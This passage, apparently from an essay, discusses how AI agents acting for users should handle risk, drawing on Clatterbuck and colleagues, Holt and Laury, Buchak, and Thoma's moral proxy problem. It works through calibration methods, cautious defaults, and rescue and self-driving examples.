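People also vary too much for one setting to suit everyone. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, 13% to 29% were risk neutral, and 6% to 15% were risk seeking, depending on the condition. An agent that writes someone's emails or arranges their meetings misrepresents them if it is much bolder than they are.

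One reply is that people accept limits on risks that fall on others, so a user's taste for fast driving shouldn't decide how an autonomous car treats pedestrians. Another is that developers share responsibility for what their agents do, which gives them reason to refuse extreme settings. A user's own attitudes to risk can also conflict. Someone who picks the safest option for every investment may end up with too little to live on, another risk they wanted to avoid. These replies support limiting how far agents copy users' attitudes more than ignoring those attitudes, and Clatterbuck and colleagues describe intermediate designs, such as copying users only within a range that developers consider reasonable.

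A developer who knows nothing about a user still needs to assume a default attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, if the seat belts in your car are broken, you should ask your passengers before driving them, but you don't need their permission to be late because you were fixing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of a loss but overlooks the harm of a missed gain. Treating losses as the worse error already presupposes risk aversion, so the principle can't justify a cautious default to someone who isn't risk-averse.

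### Why fine calibration may fail

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools partly because they doubt that developers can measure a user's attitude to risk precisely. As in the behavioural studies, different methods rank the same people's caution differently, and no single theory of risk fits everyone. A detailed model would therefore tend to fit the quirks of the questions asked.

Hypothetical questions also make people seem less cautious than they are. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the money, and that larger stakes made them more cautious only when the payments were real. An agent calibrated on imaginary lotteries would therefore take too much risk, especially when the stakes were high. Any questionnaire about disasters has this problem, because its questions have to be hypothetical.

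Their alternative is to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sort them into five classes by their answers. The agent would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour within one area, such as travel, without carrying the adjustment over to another, such as health.

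Clatterbuck and colleagues haven't tested this scheme, and it relies on self-reports, which are stable but predict poorly how often people take risks. The scheme also leaves much of the decision to designers. A user's answer determines whether they arrive earlier or later than other users, but the designers decide that average caution means three hours.

### Reasonable choices that add up badly

A machine that copied each user perfectly could still produce results that hardly anyone would want. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, even though the gamble saves 1.5 people on average, and Thoma considers that choice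 neither irrational nor immoral.

Now suppose a designer has to program the response to 100 such emergencies, all independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so the cautious rule now looks hard to defend.

In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A human driver might reasonably stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%.

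The right design depends on whom the machine acts for. If it acts for the individual user, it should be able to follow that user's aversion to risk. If it acts for a designer or regulator who controls many machines, it should be risk neutral in each choice. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that both answers have drawbacks. Copying individuals' risk aversion almost certainly means more deaths in the long run. Risk neutrality gives companies or governments control over decisions that people used to make for themselves, on matters where reasonable people disagree. It also leaves owners to live with choices they would have refused to make. Sharing responsibility between owners and designers doesn't avoid the problem, because the machine can follow only one rule in a given emergency.

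The argument is weaker when the gamble gains less on average. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. After 100 emergencies, always gambling would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain option. It would take roughly 14,000 emergencies to bring that chance below 5%. A national regulator might see that many, but a single rescue service wouldn't.

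As Thoma specifies, the argument also requires known odds and independent cases. Everyday driving risks come close to meeting these conditions, but a catastrophe that ends the series does not, nor does a mistake that every machine shares. Suppose 100,000 cars each cross a different owner's meadow, and each owner independently has a 0.1% chance of minding. The average loss will almost certainly be close to 9 minutes, with only about a 0.7% chance of exceeding the 10 minutes that the road takes. If the cars all learned from the same data and share one mistaken belief about meadows, there is a 0.1% chance that every crossing results in a loss of 4,005 minutes, and adding more cars does not reduce that chance. A designer who considers the whole fleet therefore has reason to make the cars bolder than their owners about traffic jams, but not about gaps in the cars' knowledge.
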